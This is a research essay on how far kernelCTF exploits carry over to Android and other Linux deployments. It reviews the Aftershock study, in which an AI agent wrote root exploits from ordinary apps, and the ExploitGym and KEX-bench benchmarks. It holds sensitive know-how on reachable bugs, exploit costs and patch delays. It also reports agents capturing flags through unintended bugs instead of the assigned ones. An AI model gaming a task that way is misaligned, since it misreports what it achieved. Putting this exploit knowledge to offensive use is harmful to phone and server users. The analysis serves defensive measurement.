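On Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones, Maar found that an app could still use the core system calls for memory, files, timers, futex locks and basic networking. It could also reach the graphics driver, shared graphics memory and Binder, which Android apps and services use to exchange messages. Some models exposed a few more devices, such as AI processors. Maar doesn't claim the list is complete, and it can change between models and Android releases.

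Other processes on the same phone have different access. Google Project Zero (2026), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, found that the SELinux domain for media decoders could open BigWave, a driver for the Pixel's video hardware. An attacker who takes over a decoder gains that access too. The team's attack on the Pixel 9 began with a flaw in a Dolby decoder and gained root with two exploits and no action by the victim (Google Project Zero, 2026). Drivers from phone and chip makers are a separate way into the kernel that the kernelCTF corpus does not cover.

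### What Google builds into the kernel

Google compiles one core kernel, the Generic Kernel Image (GKI), for all Android manufacturers, who add their own drivers as modules. The GKI comes from the Android Common Kernel, Google's modified version of Linux (Shehada and Qian, *Aftershock*, 2026).

This kernel includes netfilter. In *ANDROID*, a note on a change to the GKI, Kroah-Hartman wrote that the base kernel should already contain all the netfilter functions Android requires. The change stopped manufacturers' modules from calling those functions, so manufacturers would probably find it hard to add nf_tables as their own module.

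It is less clear whether Google includes nf_tables. The Android Open Source Project's *Kernel changes* lists Google's modifications to netfilter, which are all in the older iptables code. That suggests Android's firewall relies on iptables, but nf_tables could still be present. Google does not appear to have published a plain answer about user namespaces either. For a particular phone, the CONFIG_NF_TABLES and CONFIG_USER_NS options in its kernel configuration show whether each feature is included.

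The kernel may contain code that an app can't reach. In *ANDROID*, another note on the GKI, Żenczykowski switched on several traffic-control options, including one that limits the rate of packets. Configuring traffic control requires CAP_NET_ADMIN, which an ordinary app doesn't have. The configuration file would therefore confirm the first of the four conditions for reachability but not show whether the last is met.

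### CVE-2023-21400: open to some system processes, closed to apps

Google's seccomp filter has blocked Android apps from using io_uring since at least June 2023. But in July 2023, Google patched CVE-2023-21400, an io_uring bug that researchers had exploited on a Pixel 7. Solar Designer asked on a security mailing list whether the filter had failed.

Koczka, who works on kernelCTF, replied that the exploit had probably started from a process with no filter. Android starts each app by copying a template process called Zygote, and only processes copied from Zygote get the filter. System services don't get it, and neither does the adb shell, a command line that developers open on a phone from a computer. A malicious app would have to take over a system component before it could use the io_uring bug to become root.

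Google was also preparing an SELinux policy that would restrict io_uring to fastbootd and snapuserd, two system programs involved in installing and updating Android. The policy would also deny io_uring to the adb shell's own service.

Google rated the bug "Moderate". Koczka, giving a personal opinion, thought the rating might reflect where the attacker starts, because Google treats a step from a system component to root as less serious than an attack on the kernel from an app. That explanation fits the way Android applies the filter. The exploit works from a developer's shell on a Pixel 7 but not from an installed app, so "works on Android" would be an incomplete record.

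### *Aftershock*: from 10,301 bugs to 17 exploits

Shehada and Qian, of the University of California, Riverside, collected 10,301 Linux kernel CVEs disclosed between January 2024 and September 2026, then narrowed the list in stages.

| Stage | Bugs left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel CVEs | 10,301 | |
| In code that might matter on Android | 1,233 | 12.0% |
| Might corrupt or reveal kernel memory | 612 | 49.6% |
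| Passed checks against a specific Android kernel | 152 | 24.8% |
| Triggered from an ordinary app | 38 | 25.0% |
| Exploited to gain root | 17 | 44.7% |

The first stage used no AI. It kept a bug if the patch changed at least one file on a list of source code that apps might reach, unless the bug's description said it required elevated capabilities. This exception could discard a bug that also has a route that doesn't need them, because a description that mentions CAP_NET_ADMIN may cover only the route its author knew about.

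Next, a language model read each patch and the surrounding code, and rejected bugs that could only crash the kernel or waste resources. A model then picked an Android kernel released in the year before the fix. It checked that the kernel contained the flawed code and the required settings, that an app would need no special privilege, and that the bug could still damage or reveal memory. If a kernel failed any of these checks, the model could try up to two more.

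An AI agent using gpt-5.6-sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, tried to trigger each of the 152 remaining bugs on a virtual Android device, with the public patch as a guide. An attempt counted only if it started from an installed app in the `untrusted_app` domain, not from a program launched in the adb shell. A bug like CVE-2023-21400 would therefore have failed at this stage unless the agent found another way to reach it.

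The agent then tried to write an app that gained root through each of the 38 bugs it had triggered. It had no general internet access, so it couldn't copy public exploits. A separate program installed each app on a fresh virtual device with Android's normal protections switched on. To succeed, the app had to become root, stop SELinux from enforcing its policy and read a secret file. Seventeen apps succeeded, and a review by another model confirmed that each had used the intended bug.

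### Why most candidates failed

The agent could not trigger 114 of the 152 bugs. Permission restrictions blocked over 60% of these, and disabled kernel settings blocked about 20%. Other features of the test system blocked the rest.

Permissions therefore stopped at least 69 bugs that a model had read the code for and judged to need no special privilege. Only a quarter of the bugs that passed this check could be confirmed by running them. The agent may have missed a route to some of the others, but estimates of Android reachability based on reading source code are still likely to be too high.

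Shehada and Qian also tried a simpler method on 25 randomly chosen CVEs, asking an agent to judge each one directly against a single Android kernel. The agent considered two of them, or 8%, worth trying to trigger from an app. In the main study, 152 of 10,301 bugs, or 1.5%, reached that stage. Either the simpler method accepted too many bugs or the main study's filters discarded some that apps can reach, but two bugs are too few to tell which.

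The agent triggered 38 bugs but did not produce a confirmed exploit for 21 of them. It reached its $1,250 spending limit on 16 and concluded that the other five offered no workable way to root. One of those five, for example, could damage only unused space at the end of a network packet. An app can still reach all 21 bugs. Shehada and Qian treat the 17 bugs with confirmed exploits as a lower bound on how many are exploitable, since a larger budget would probably have produced more.

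### Cost, reliability and tests on phones

A successful exploit took a median of 14.3 hours of the agent's time and $321 in model fees. Model fees for screening and all attempts, successful or not, came to $28,770, excluding work done after an exploit first passed the test. That is $1,692 per confirmed exploit, or about 8% of kernelCTF's $21,337 base reward. Nearly three quarters of the $28,770 went to the 21 bugs that the agent triggered but did not exploit within the rules. Making some exploits more reliable and adapting all the exploits to other kernels cost about $4,800 more.

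Shehada and Qian ran each exploit ten times on fresh virtual devices. The median success rate was 90%, and 15 of the 17 exploits worked at least eight times. Of the other two, one worked three times and the other once. The agent also adapted every exploit to two other kernel builds, and all 34 adapted versions passed the same test.

They then tried nine of the bugs on physical Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, in 14 combinations of bug, phone and Android version. Twelve succeeded, and every bug worked on at least one phone. Both failures involved CVE-2025-39977. It worked on the Pixel 10, but timing differences made it fail on the Pixel 9 under both Android 14 and Android 16.

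These results are strong evidence of reachability on real hardware. Tests on virtual devices alone would have been weaker evidence, because those devices might have exposed something that a phone does not. But the phones ran older factory software that still contained the bugs, so the tests don't show that a phone with current updates is vulnerable to any of the nine.

Some of the 17 bugs would be of little use to an attacker on a desktop. CVE-2024-46740 and CVE-2024-56554, for example, are in Binder, which few ordinary Linux systems use. Android blocks many of the interfaces that bounty entrants attack, but it also exposes some that their test machines probably lack.

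### What the study implies for bounty exploits

The 17 exploits amount to 0.17% of the CVEs in the study. Most kernel CVEs have no working exploit on any system, while every entry in the kernelCTF corpus has one, so this percentage doesn't measure the share of desktop exploits that would carry over to Android.

Ten of the 38 triggered bugs already had public exploits, and the agent succeeded on seven of them. That 70% can't be used as the share for the corpus either, because Shehada and Qian looked for public exploits only among bugs that an app had already triggered. Their count therefore excludes published exploits for bugs that apps can't reach.

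Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would try to trigger every bug in the kernelCTF corpus from an Android app. *Patch-to-PoC*, an earlier study that Shehada and Qian cite, tested whether AI agents could reproduce kernel bugs in environments prepared for kernelCTF, not whether an Android app could trigger them.

*Aftershock* gives a minimum. At least five of the ten bugs with public exploits also have kernelCTF submissions: CVE-2024-36972, CVE-2026-23394, CVE-2026-43074, Bad Epoll and GhostLock. Five is about 4% of the roughly 130 bugs that Bad Epoll's discoverers counted in the bounty. The true number is probably higher, because the study left out bugs disclosed before 2024. The minimum is consistent with the discoverers' estimate that about ten of the 130 are candidates for gaining root on Android.

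The agent produced confirmed exploits for two of the five, CVE-2024-36972 and GhostLock. It came close on the others. With CVE-2026-43074, a program started from the adb shell became root, but the agent couldn't make the attack work from an app before its budget ran out. With Bad Epoll, an app became root and disabled SELinux, but it had damaged the kernel too badly to finish the test.

The list of 38 also makes it possible to check other well-known bugs from the same period.

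| Bug | Does an ordinary desktop user need a user namespace? | Did the agent trigger it from an Android app? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-26809 (nf_tables) | Yes | Not on the list |
| CVE-2026-23111 (nf_tables) | Yes | Not on the list |
| CVE-2025-38617 (packet sockets) | Yes | Not on the list |
| CVE-2026-53264 (traffic control) | Yes | Not on the list |
| OVSwrap | Yes | Not on the list |
| Fragnesia | Yes | Not on the list |
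| Dirty Frag's IPsec flaw | Yes | Yes, and exploited it |
| Copy Fail | No | Not on the list |
| Dirty Frag's RxRPC flaw | No | Not on the list |
| CVE-2024-50264 (virtual machine sockets) | No | Not on the list |
| CVE-2026-43074 (epoll) | No | Yes, but no confirmed exploit |
| Bad Epoll | No | Yes, but no confirmed exploit |
| GhostLock | No | Yes, and exploited it |

Only one of the seven bugs that need a user namespace is on the list, compared with three of the six that don't. These are famous bugs rather than a random sample, and a bug can be missing because a filter wrongly removed it or because the agent failed to find a route. Still, this pattern is expected if apps can't normally get CAP_NET_ADMIN.

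A bug that doesn't require user namespaces is evidently not always reachable on Android. Copy Fail, the RxRPC flaw and CVE-2024-50264 all require an unusual type of socket, and SELinux's limits on sockets probably keep apps from reaching them. The epoll and futex bugs need only basic system calls that apps depend on.

### Dirty Frag's IPsec flaw on a Pixel 10

The IPsec flaw, CVE-2026-43284, is the exception in the table. On desktops, the route to it is XFRM netlink, the messages that programs with CAP_NET_ADMIN use to set up IPsec connections, according to a CloudLinux advisory quoted in The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel Dirty Frag LPE Exploit Enables Root Access Across Major Distributions* (2026).

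Shehada and Qian's agent exploited Dirty Frag's IPsec flaw from an ordinary Android app. The exploit succeeded in all ten runs on virtual devices and also worked on a Pixel 10 with Android 16. It was among the easiest to move to other kernels because the agent didn't have to change the code. GrapheneOS, which develops a hardened version of Android, had said in May 2026 that Android's SELinux policy blocked Dirty Frag. That may be true of the exploit as published, and of the RxRPC flaw.

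Shehada and Qian do not name the interface that the app used. Under their rules, the app had an ordinary user ID, ran in the `untrusted_app` domain and could not rely on help that the test setup had provided using root privileges. So the app either obtained CAP_NET_ADMIN in a namespace or reached the flawed code without holding that capability itself.

The second explanation seems more likely. If apps could create a user namespace and use all the capabilities inside it, the agent would probably have triggered some of the traffic-control or nf_tables bugs too. This is only an inference, because SELinux could block the sockets for those subsystems separately.

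Android therefore reverses the situation on Ubuntu, where attackers use the RxRPC flaw because the default policy blocks the IPsec route. On the Pixel, the IPsec flaw worked, while the RxRPC flaw is not on the list of bugs that the agent triggered. Anyone who assumed that every bug labelled "needs a user namespace" fails on Android would have misclassified CVE-2026-43284.

### GhostLock on Pixel and Samsung phones

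GhostLock's success on Android is easier to explain, because Maar found that apps can reach the futex interface. According to Nebula Security, the attack requires only one kernel setting, CONFIG_FUTEX_PI, which supports priority-aware locks.

Nebula demonstrated an attack called IonStack on Android 17 in June 2026. Pplware's *Android 17* reports that the victim only had to open a malicious link in Firefox. A browser flaw let the attacker run code inside Firefox's process, and a kernel flaw more than 15 years old then gave them root access. Pplware doesn't name the kernel flaw, but it was GhostLock. The victim never installed a malicious app, so a bug that apps can reach may also be useful to an attacker who has taken over a legitimate app.

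In *Aftershock*, the agent's GhostLock exploit worked in nine of ten runs on virtual devices, and it also worked on the Pixel 9 and Pixel 10. Adapting it to two other kernels cost $156 and $369 in model fees. The same work for Dirty Frag's IPsec flaw cost less than $2 each time.

Other manufacturers' protections can add to that work. Mobile Hacking Lab's *Porting ghostlock (CVE-2026-43499) to the Samsung Galaxy A17* describes adapting the public exploit to an inexpensive Samsung phone. The original exploit gains root by changing the kernel's record of the attacker's identity. Samsung protects that record even from the kernel, so the change silently failed in more than 20 otherwise clean runs. Another setting made the phone restart each time the attack succeeded. The researchers eventually got a stable root shell, but only after reworking or replacing almost everything after the first stage.

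Samsung's protections made GhostLock much harder to exploit on the A17, but the flawed code was as reachable there as on a Pixel. Maar gives similar reasons for avoiding general Linux bugs when attacking phones from several manufacturers. Kernel versions, manufacturers' changes and the amount of memory can affect whether such an exploit works. Testing only Pixels could therefore show that an app can reach a bug in the common kernel, but it would be weaker evidence of how easy the bug is to exploit on other phones.

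### How long phones stay exposed

The June 2026 security update, which Pplware advised readers to check for, probably did not protect Pixels from GhostLock. Shehada and Qian found that Google shipped a fix to Pixels 62 days after an explicit account of how to exploit GhostLock on Android appeared. Nebula published the second part of its IonStack series on July 7, and the part about Android presumably came later, so the fix is unlikely to have reached Pixels before September.

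The delay was not unusual. For eight combinations of bug and Pixel model that Google patched during the study, the fix took a median of 181 days to get from upstream Linux to the phone. Nine other combinations were still unpatched in the latest software that Shehada and Qian examined. In 64% of the Pixel software images in the study, at least one of the 17 exploited bugs was present even though it already had a public CVE when Google released the image.

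Most of the delay came after the fix had reached Google's common kernel. When a monthly GKI branch was vulnerable and later received a patch, the median wait was only 21.5 days. But Pixels use particular dated branches of that kernel, which receive only selected fixes. For example, a branch with the fix for CVE-2026-31648 was available on July 1, 2026, but the Pixel 10 was still on an unpatched branch in mid-September, after three software releases and two kernel updates.

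Google's monthly Android Security Bulletins, which list fixed vulnerabilities, had mentioned only three of the 17 exploited bugs. Anyone who used the bulletins to decide which kernel bugs matter on Android would have missed the other 14. Shehada and Qian suggest that fixes missing from the bulletins may get no special priority and wait for a broader kernel update.

The 17 bugs together covered the whole period in which Google had sold the Pixel 9 and Pixel 10. An attacker with these exploits could have kept access to either model by switching to another bug whenever Google fixed the current one. OtterSec reached a similar conclusion about Ubuntu and Debian in 2024, but its researcher wrote the exploits by hand and relied on nf_tables, which an Android app probably can't reach.

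## ExploitGym: a bounty corpus used to test AI models

*ExploitGym*, a benchmark from May 2026, measures whether AI agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of its tasks are kernel bugs from Google's bounty. AI companies now quote scores on it when they release models. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, and reported a 51% relative improvement on the benchmark over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities*. ITPro doesn't give either model's score.

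OpenAI had earlier reported 33.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a broadly available model, according to the security vendor Penligent. That would be about 300 tasks. OpenAI used a longer run than the benchmark's usual two hours, so the score isn't comparable with two-hour results. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Cyber with GPT-5.6 Cyber, not Sol, so adding 51% to Sol's score doesn't give a score for GPT-6 Cyber.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, shows that the model produced more successful exploits than Mythos 5, the company's previous best model. Mythos 5.2 followed in November, but the security score in NewsBricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* is for identifying vulnerabilities, not exploiting them.

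These overall scores combine the kernel with other software. The latest kernel-only results appear to be the original ones from May. In those results, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 22 of 193 kernel tasks with the defenses switched off. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

### What an agent has to do

The benchmark originally had 898 tasks: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and 193 in the Linux kernel. The version Anthropic used in September had 869, including 186 for the kernel, so percentages from different months have slightly different denominators.

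The kernel tasks come from kernelCTF and from syzbot, Google's service that continuously fuzzes Linux. Every kernelCTF entry includes a complete exploit. The researchers, working with AI agents, reduced each exploit to a short program that only triggers the bug. For the syzbot bugs, they used the trigger programs that came with the reports.

Someone has already used each kernelCTF bug to become root, but a fuzzer report from syzbot shows only that a bug exists. Some syzbot tasks may be impossible, so the highest achievable score is unknown. *ExploitGym* counts the two groups together, so readers also can't tell how much of a model's score comes from the kernelCTF bugs.

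The agent receives the kernel's source code and settings, the compiled kernel, a description of the bug and the trigger program, but normally not the patch. It has two hours to attack a virtual machine where its programs run as an ordinary user inside NsJail, the sandbox that kernelCTF also uses. The flag is on a disk device that root inside a user namespace can't open.

Agents can download software packages but can't search the web, so they can't fetch a published kernelCTF exploit. They might still reproduce one from their training data.

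### Two kernel switches

ExploitGym can turn two kernel defenses on or off for each task. The first, address randomization (KASLR), places the kernel at an unpredictable location in memory each time the machine starts. With KASLR off, an agent can work out from the compiled kernel where everything will be in memory. The second defense prevents ordinary users from creating user namespaces.

KASLR makes an exploit harder to write, while blocking user namespaces makes some bugs impossible to exploit from an ordinary account and doesn't affect the rest. Turning each defense on or off gives four possible test conditions.

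| | Users can create namespaces | Users can't create namespaces |
|---|---|---|
| **KASLR off** | The main test | No published result |
| **KASLR on** | No published result | The re-run, apparently |

For their second test, the researchers re-ran the successful tasks with "standard security mitigations" enabled. They presumably turned on KASLR and blocked user namespaces, since both are on the benchmark's list of kernel mitigations, but they don't say so outright.

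Calling that combination "standard" is questionable, because Debian, Fedora and RHEL use KASLR but let ordinary users create user namespaces (the lower left cell of the table). The re-run is closer to a container with a default seccomp filter, or to a server whose administrator has turned user namespaces off. An ordinary distribution would match the main test's condition only if someone disabled KASLR on purpose.

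The namespace switch also may not have worked on every task. The researchers used Debian's old switch, `kernel.unprivileged_userns_clone`, which upstream Linux lacks, and *ExploitGym* doesn't mention adding Debian's patch. syzbot mostly tests upstream kernels and supplies them already compiled. If the researchers used those kernels unchanged, the setting would have been missing, and users might still have been able to create namespaces during the re-run. The sandbox might have blocked namespaces instead, since its policy also restricts them.

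### How the judge checks which bug the agent used

To solve a task, the agent must capture the flag using the bug it was given. Old kernels contain plenty of other bugs, so a second AI agent, the judge, examines the exploit and the record of the attempt. It rejects exploits that rely on a different bug or reproduce a known public exploit.

To test the judges, two of the researchers reviewed a sample of successful attempts by hand and settled on answers for 58 of them. A judge based on GPT-5.5 matched their answers on all 58. One based on Claude Opus 4.6 matched 56, and both mistakes were accepting an exploit for an unrelated bug. For most models, the researchers used both judges and resolved disagreements themselves. Only the Claude judge checked the Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview runs.

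The check lowers the scores substantially. Across all 898 tasks, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the intended bug for only 120 of them. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 and used the intended bug for 157. Often, an agent studying one flaw noticed a more useful one nearby and switched to it.

In its own tests for the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic had each model judge its own exploits. A lenient judge would inflate the score, and this would be harder to notice without a second judge.

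### Kernel results with defenses off and on

| Model | Solved with defenses off | Share of 193 | Still solved in the re-run | Share of 193 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 11.4% | 8 | At least 4.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 6.2% | 3 | At least 1.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 0.5% | 1 | At least 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 0.5% | 0 | Unknown |

Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 solved no kernel tasks. Claude Mythos Preview solved more tasks than GPT-5.5 overall, but only about half as many kernel tasks.

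The shares in the last column are minimums because the researchers re-ran only the tasks that a model had already solved. Each model normally had one attempt at each task, so GPT-5.5 might have solved some of the other 171 kernel tasks on a second attempt, even with the defenses on.

Kernel defenses were not unusually effective, although one of them can make a task impossible. GPT-5.5 kept 36% of its 22 kernel successes in the re-run, compared with 14% for ordinary programs and 11% for the browser engine. Claude Mythos Preview kept 25% of its 12 kernel successes, compared with 23% for ordinary programs and 45% for the browser engine. The kernel counts are so small that these differences don't show much about either model.

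### Lost reachability and lost skill

GPT-5.5 lost 14 of its 22 kernel successes, or about two thirds. These failures had different causes, so that fraction doesn't measure how often the defenses stopped the model.

With unprivileged user namespaces blocked, no model could exploit an nf_tables bug from an ordinary account, so failing such a task doesn't show how well GPT-5.5 writes exploits. A bug like GhostLock would still be reachable. If the agent exploits it with KASLR off but fails with KASLR on, it probably wasn't skilled enough to find the kernel's location in memory.

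The first failure is lost reachability and the second is lost skill. Separating them requires knowing how many of the 22 bugs need a namespace. If *n* of them do, and the switch worked, GPT-5.5 could reach 22 − *n* bugs in the re-run and exploited 8 of them, a success rate of 8 / (22 − *n*).

| Bugs among the 22 that need a namespace | Bugs still reachable | Success rate on those |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 36% |
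| 5 | 17 | 47% |
| 10 | 12 | 67% |
| 14 | 8 | 100% |

Blocking namespaces had no effect in the first row, but it explains the whole drop in the last row, where KASLR had no effect. The published results fit every row. Google's 2023 review found that 44% of its bounty exploits needed a namespace, which would be about 10 of the 22. But these tasks also include fuzzer bugs and are limited to those GPT-5.5 solved, so 67% is only an illustration.

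Chance probably explains some of the losses too. In another kernel benchmark, *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 attempted the same 25 Linux tasks in five runs. It solved about ten per run but 21 at least once, so it solved many tasks on some runs and failed them on others. If GPT-5.5 was similarly inconsistent, re-running its 22 successes with nothing changed would also have produced fewer than 22. The ExploitGym researchers published no such comparison.

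Filling this gap would cost a laboratory little. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task across the benchmark, so re-running its 22 kernel successes with KASLR on and namespaces allowed would cost about $760. A second re-run with both defenses off, to measure the effect of chance, would cost about the same. Kernel tasks may cost more than the average, but the total would still be small.

Even a complete set of results would not cover Android, a gap that *ExploitGym* lists among its limitations. The re-run is no substitute for testing on Android, because Android restricts much more than namespaces.

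### How other AI tests handle user namespaces

Jang and colleagues' benchmark, KEX-bench, came out in September 2026 and covers 20 Linux and 20 Windows bugs. The agent has to achieve one step toward becoming root, such as finding the kernel's location, diverting the kernel to a chosen address, or changing a specific piece of kernel memory, but doesn't have to become root. An automatic checker inspects the kernel to confirm the result.

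The strongest model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 14 of the 25 Linux tasks without a working demonstration of the bug and 23 with one. It solved only one of the 193 kernel tasks in *ExploitGym*, where it also had a program that triggered each bug. The bugs, tools and time limits were different, but a gap this large suggests that much of the difficulty is in turning a single useful effect of a bug into root access.

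KEX-bench depends heavily on user namespaces. Of its 20 Linux bugs, 12 are in netfilter or traffic control, and these account for 16 of the 25 tasks. Jang and colleagues write that the agent's programs run under an unprivileged account, but they don't specify there whether the account could create namespaces. It almost certainly could, because all four tasks that involve overwriting kernel memory use netfilter bugs, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved all four when it had a demonstration.

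Another four tasks involve eBPF, which kernel developers have disabled for unprivileged users by default. The test machine probably allowed unprivileged eBPF as well, since Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least two of the three eBPF tasks that require finding the kernel's location, though it may have found the location some other way. On a machine that blocked both user namespaces and unprivileged eBPF, at most five of the 25 Linux tasks (20%) would remain possible through the intended bug.

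*Patch-to-PoC*, an earlier study, set models the easier goal of crashing the kernel, which they could do with 56% of the bugs. Its environments came from kernelCTF, where Google has generally let entrants create user namespaces, so the agents could probably create them too. A bug must be reachable to cause a crash, just as it must be for a full exploit.

The Mythos 5.1 system card is harder to interpret. Anthropic lists KASLR among the defenses that testers can turn on or off in *ExploitGym*, along with protections for ordinary programs and the browser engine, but leaves out user namespaces. It also doesn't say whether the defenses were on when it scored the model. If Anthropic followed the benchmark's main test, the defenses were off and the model could create namespaces. But if it used the stricter settings, a failure on a netfilter task might not reflect the model's ability at all.

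In October 2026, OpenAI instead used an AI model to search the Linux kernel for new bugs. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports 948 local privilege escalation vulnerabilities, at a cost of $1.2 million. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the process. One group of agents picked out the security-relevant parts of the kernel that users with few privileges can reach, about 7% of the code. A second group found 2,308 possible bugs there, and a third triggered 1,724 of them. Other agents then wrote root exploits for the most promising ones.

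The exploits ran on a stock desktop system with its standard protections on, so each one shows that an ordinary user could reach the bug on that system. The main *ExploitGym* test can't show this for any standard installation. Human reviewers found that 20 of the first 200 exploits had used a new bug instead of the assigned one, and OpenAI then added an independent check.

Help Net Security says only that the system came from "a commonly used distribution". That distribution may have allowed unprivileged user namespaces, as Fedora does, or restricted them, as recent Ubuntu releases do. The 948 bugs could therefore include hundreds that need a namespace, or very few.

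| Test | Could the agent's programs create user namespaces? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| *ExploitGym*, main test | Yes | The researchers describe the switch and ran this test with mitigations off |
| *ExploitGym*, re-run | Apparently not | Blocking them is on the list of mitigations, but the researchers don't state the setting |
| KEX-bench | Almost certainly | An agent running as an ordinary user solved netfilter tasks |
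| *Patch-to-PoC* | Probably | It used kernelCTF environments |
| Mythos 5.1 on *ExploitGym* | Unknown | Anthropic doesn't state which settings it scored |
| OpenAI's October run | Depends on the distribution | The target was a stock desktop system |

In most of these cases, only indirect evidence can answer the question. The *Aftershock* study of Android handled this better by counting an attack only if it started from an ordinary installed app.

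### The case for permissive settings

There are good reasons to let agents create user namespaces in a test. Whether a program can reach nf_tables depends on the machine's configuration, but the steps after that are much the same for many kernel bugs. The attacker has to control what the kernel puts in a piece of freed memory, find out where the kernel is in memory, and change the kernel's record of the attacker's credentials. A model that can do this with an nf_tables bug can probably use much of the same skill on a bug that any program can reach.

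For example, an agent able to exploit Dirty Frag's IPsec flaw could use the same skill on Copy Fail, which needs no namespace. But a test that blocked namespaces would have recorded its attempt on the IPsec flaw as a failure.

Distributions also change their settings, as Ubuntu has done with namespaces, so a test that copied one distribution's defaults might soon be out of date. A test with permissive settings can measure the same skill from one model to the next. It also keeps more tasks solvable, which matters because the best model in the original study solved only 22.

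Blocking the intended bug may not stop a capable agent. In *ExploitGym*, some agents concluded that they couldn't exploit the bug they had been given and searched the source code for another. A few ran fuzzers. The judge counts a flag captured through a different bug as a failure, which is right for comparing models on the same bug, but a different bug would serve a real attacker just as well. The number of flags captured with realistic settings would be more useful for assessing the danger to a particular kind of machine than the number of intended bugs exploited.

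A model's score on bugs that need a namespace is good but imperfect evidence of how well it could exploit other bugs. Researchers have published dozens of exploits for nf_tables and traffic control, and a model may have learned techniques that suit those subsystems particularly well. Other bugs pose different problems, such as the very precise timing that Bad Epoll requires.

Permissive settings are the better choice for measuring skill, provided the results also show which tasks depend on them. Labeling the tasks would take little work. Google already asks kernelCTF entrants to explain why their exploits use a namespace. For the syzbot bugs, the researchers could run each trigger program from an ordinary account with namespaces blocked. If the bug still occurs, it doesn't need a namespace. Otherwise, someone would have to check whether the program created a namespace only for convenience.

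## Counting how much of a corpus applies to real deployments

The share of an exploit corpus that works on real systems depends on which systems are considered, where the attacker starts and what counts as one bug. Once those are settled, the share can be found by counting the entries that meet the four conditions for reachability.

For bug *i* on deployment *d*, let *r*(*i*,*d*) be 1 if at least one known route meets all four conditions, and 0 if a known barrier closes every known route. A cell stays unknown if the published evidence doesn't settle it. With *N* bugs in the corpus, the share for one deployment is the average of its column:

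share(*d*) = [*r*(1,*d*) + *r*(2,*d*) + … + *r*(*N*,*d*)] / *N*

Some deployments matter more than others, so each gets a weight *w*(*d*), and the weights add up to 1. The deployment-weighted share is then:

weighted share = *w*(1) × share(1) + *w*(2) × share(2) + …

Every cell assumes a kernel that still has the flaw. Whether a particular machine has the patch is a separate factor.

### Five bugs on four deployments

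The table applies this to the nf_tables bug CVE-2026-23111, the traffic-control bug CVE-2026-53264, Dirty Frag and GhostLock. Dirty Frag has two rows because its two flaws have different requirements.

| Bug | RHEL 9 and its rebuilds, ordinary login | Ubuntu 26.04, ordinary login | Default Docker container on Ubuntu 26.04 | Installed app on a Pixel 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-23111 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Unknown |
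| CVE-2026-53264 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Unknown |
| Dirty Frag, IPsec flaw | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dirty Frag, RxRPC flaw | 0 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GhostLock | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Share** | **80%** | **20–40%** | **20–40%** | **40–100%** |

The low end of each range counts unknown cells as 0, and the high end counts them as 1.

The RHEL 9 column is based on closely related distributions. The exploit in STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026) targeted the CentOS Stream 9 desktop, and both Dirty Frag cells are based on AlmaLinux 9. If the optional package containing the RxRPC module is installed, all five rows in this column would be 1.

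The zeros for Ubuntu come from AppArmor, which denies ordinary programs the capabilities these routes need. Ubuntu 26.04 may never have shipped with CVE-2026-23111, because it came out two months after the fix. Its zero for that flaw means that Ubuntu's default policy would have blocked the known routes on a vulnerable kernel. The RxRPC cell is unknown because Kim's demonstration used Ubuntu 24.04, although the same module probably loads on 26.04.

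Docker's default filter accounts for the zeros in the Docker column. GhostLock gets past it, and a security notice from the cloud platform Cozystack, *CVE-2026-43499 (GhostLock)* (2026), also lists container escape as a possible result. The filter doesn't appear to block RxRPC sockets, but it might still block something else the exploit needs.

The Android range is very wide because three values are unknown. All three would be 1 only if an app could get past Android's limits on sockets and, for the nf_tables and traffic-control bugs, also had CAP_NET_ADMIN. That is unlikely, so the true share for these five bugs is probably 40%. But filling in the likely values would hide how little testing supports them.

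The result depends on whether the table counts flaws or exploits. Kim published Dirty Frag as one exploit, and counting it as one entry gives a corpus of four. The share that applies to RHEL 9 then rises from 80% to 100%, and the share that applies to Ubuntu 26.04 rises from 20–40% to 25–50%. Exploits are the better unit for estimating what an attacker can do with published code, but flaws are better for deciding what to patch.

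The Ubuntu release matters even more. On 24.04, a known bypass restores an ordinary program's capabilities, and the RxRPC module loads. Probably all five bugs would count as reachable there, compared with one or two on 26.04. The count in a column labelled only "Ubuntu" would therefore depend on which release it referred to.

These percentages describe five well-known bugs that illustrate different barriers, so they are not an estimate for the whole kernelCTF corpus. That would require a random sample. Sampling 30 of the roughly 130 bugs in the corpus would give the share for one deployment to within about 15 percentage points, provided that someone could determine whether each sampled bug applies to that deployment.

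### How much the weights matter

Both sets of weights below are invented. The first might suit a university where many people log in to shared servers, and the second a company that runs most of its software in containers.

| Invented weights | RHEL 9 login | Ubuntu 26.04 login | Docker container | Android app | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 62–68% |
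| Container company | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 28–50% |

The two ranges don't overlap, even though the bugs and the cells are the same. Someone could make the corpus look dangerous or harmless just by choosing the weights. The only limit is that a weighted share must lie between the lowest and highest column shares.

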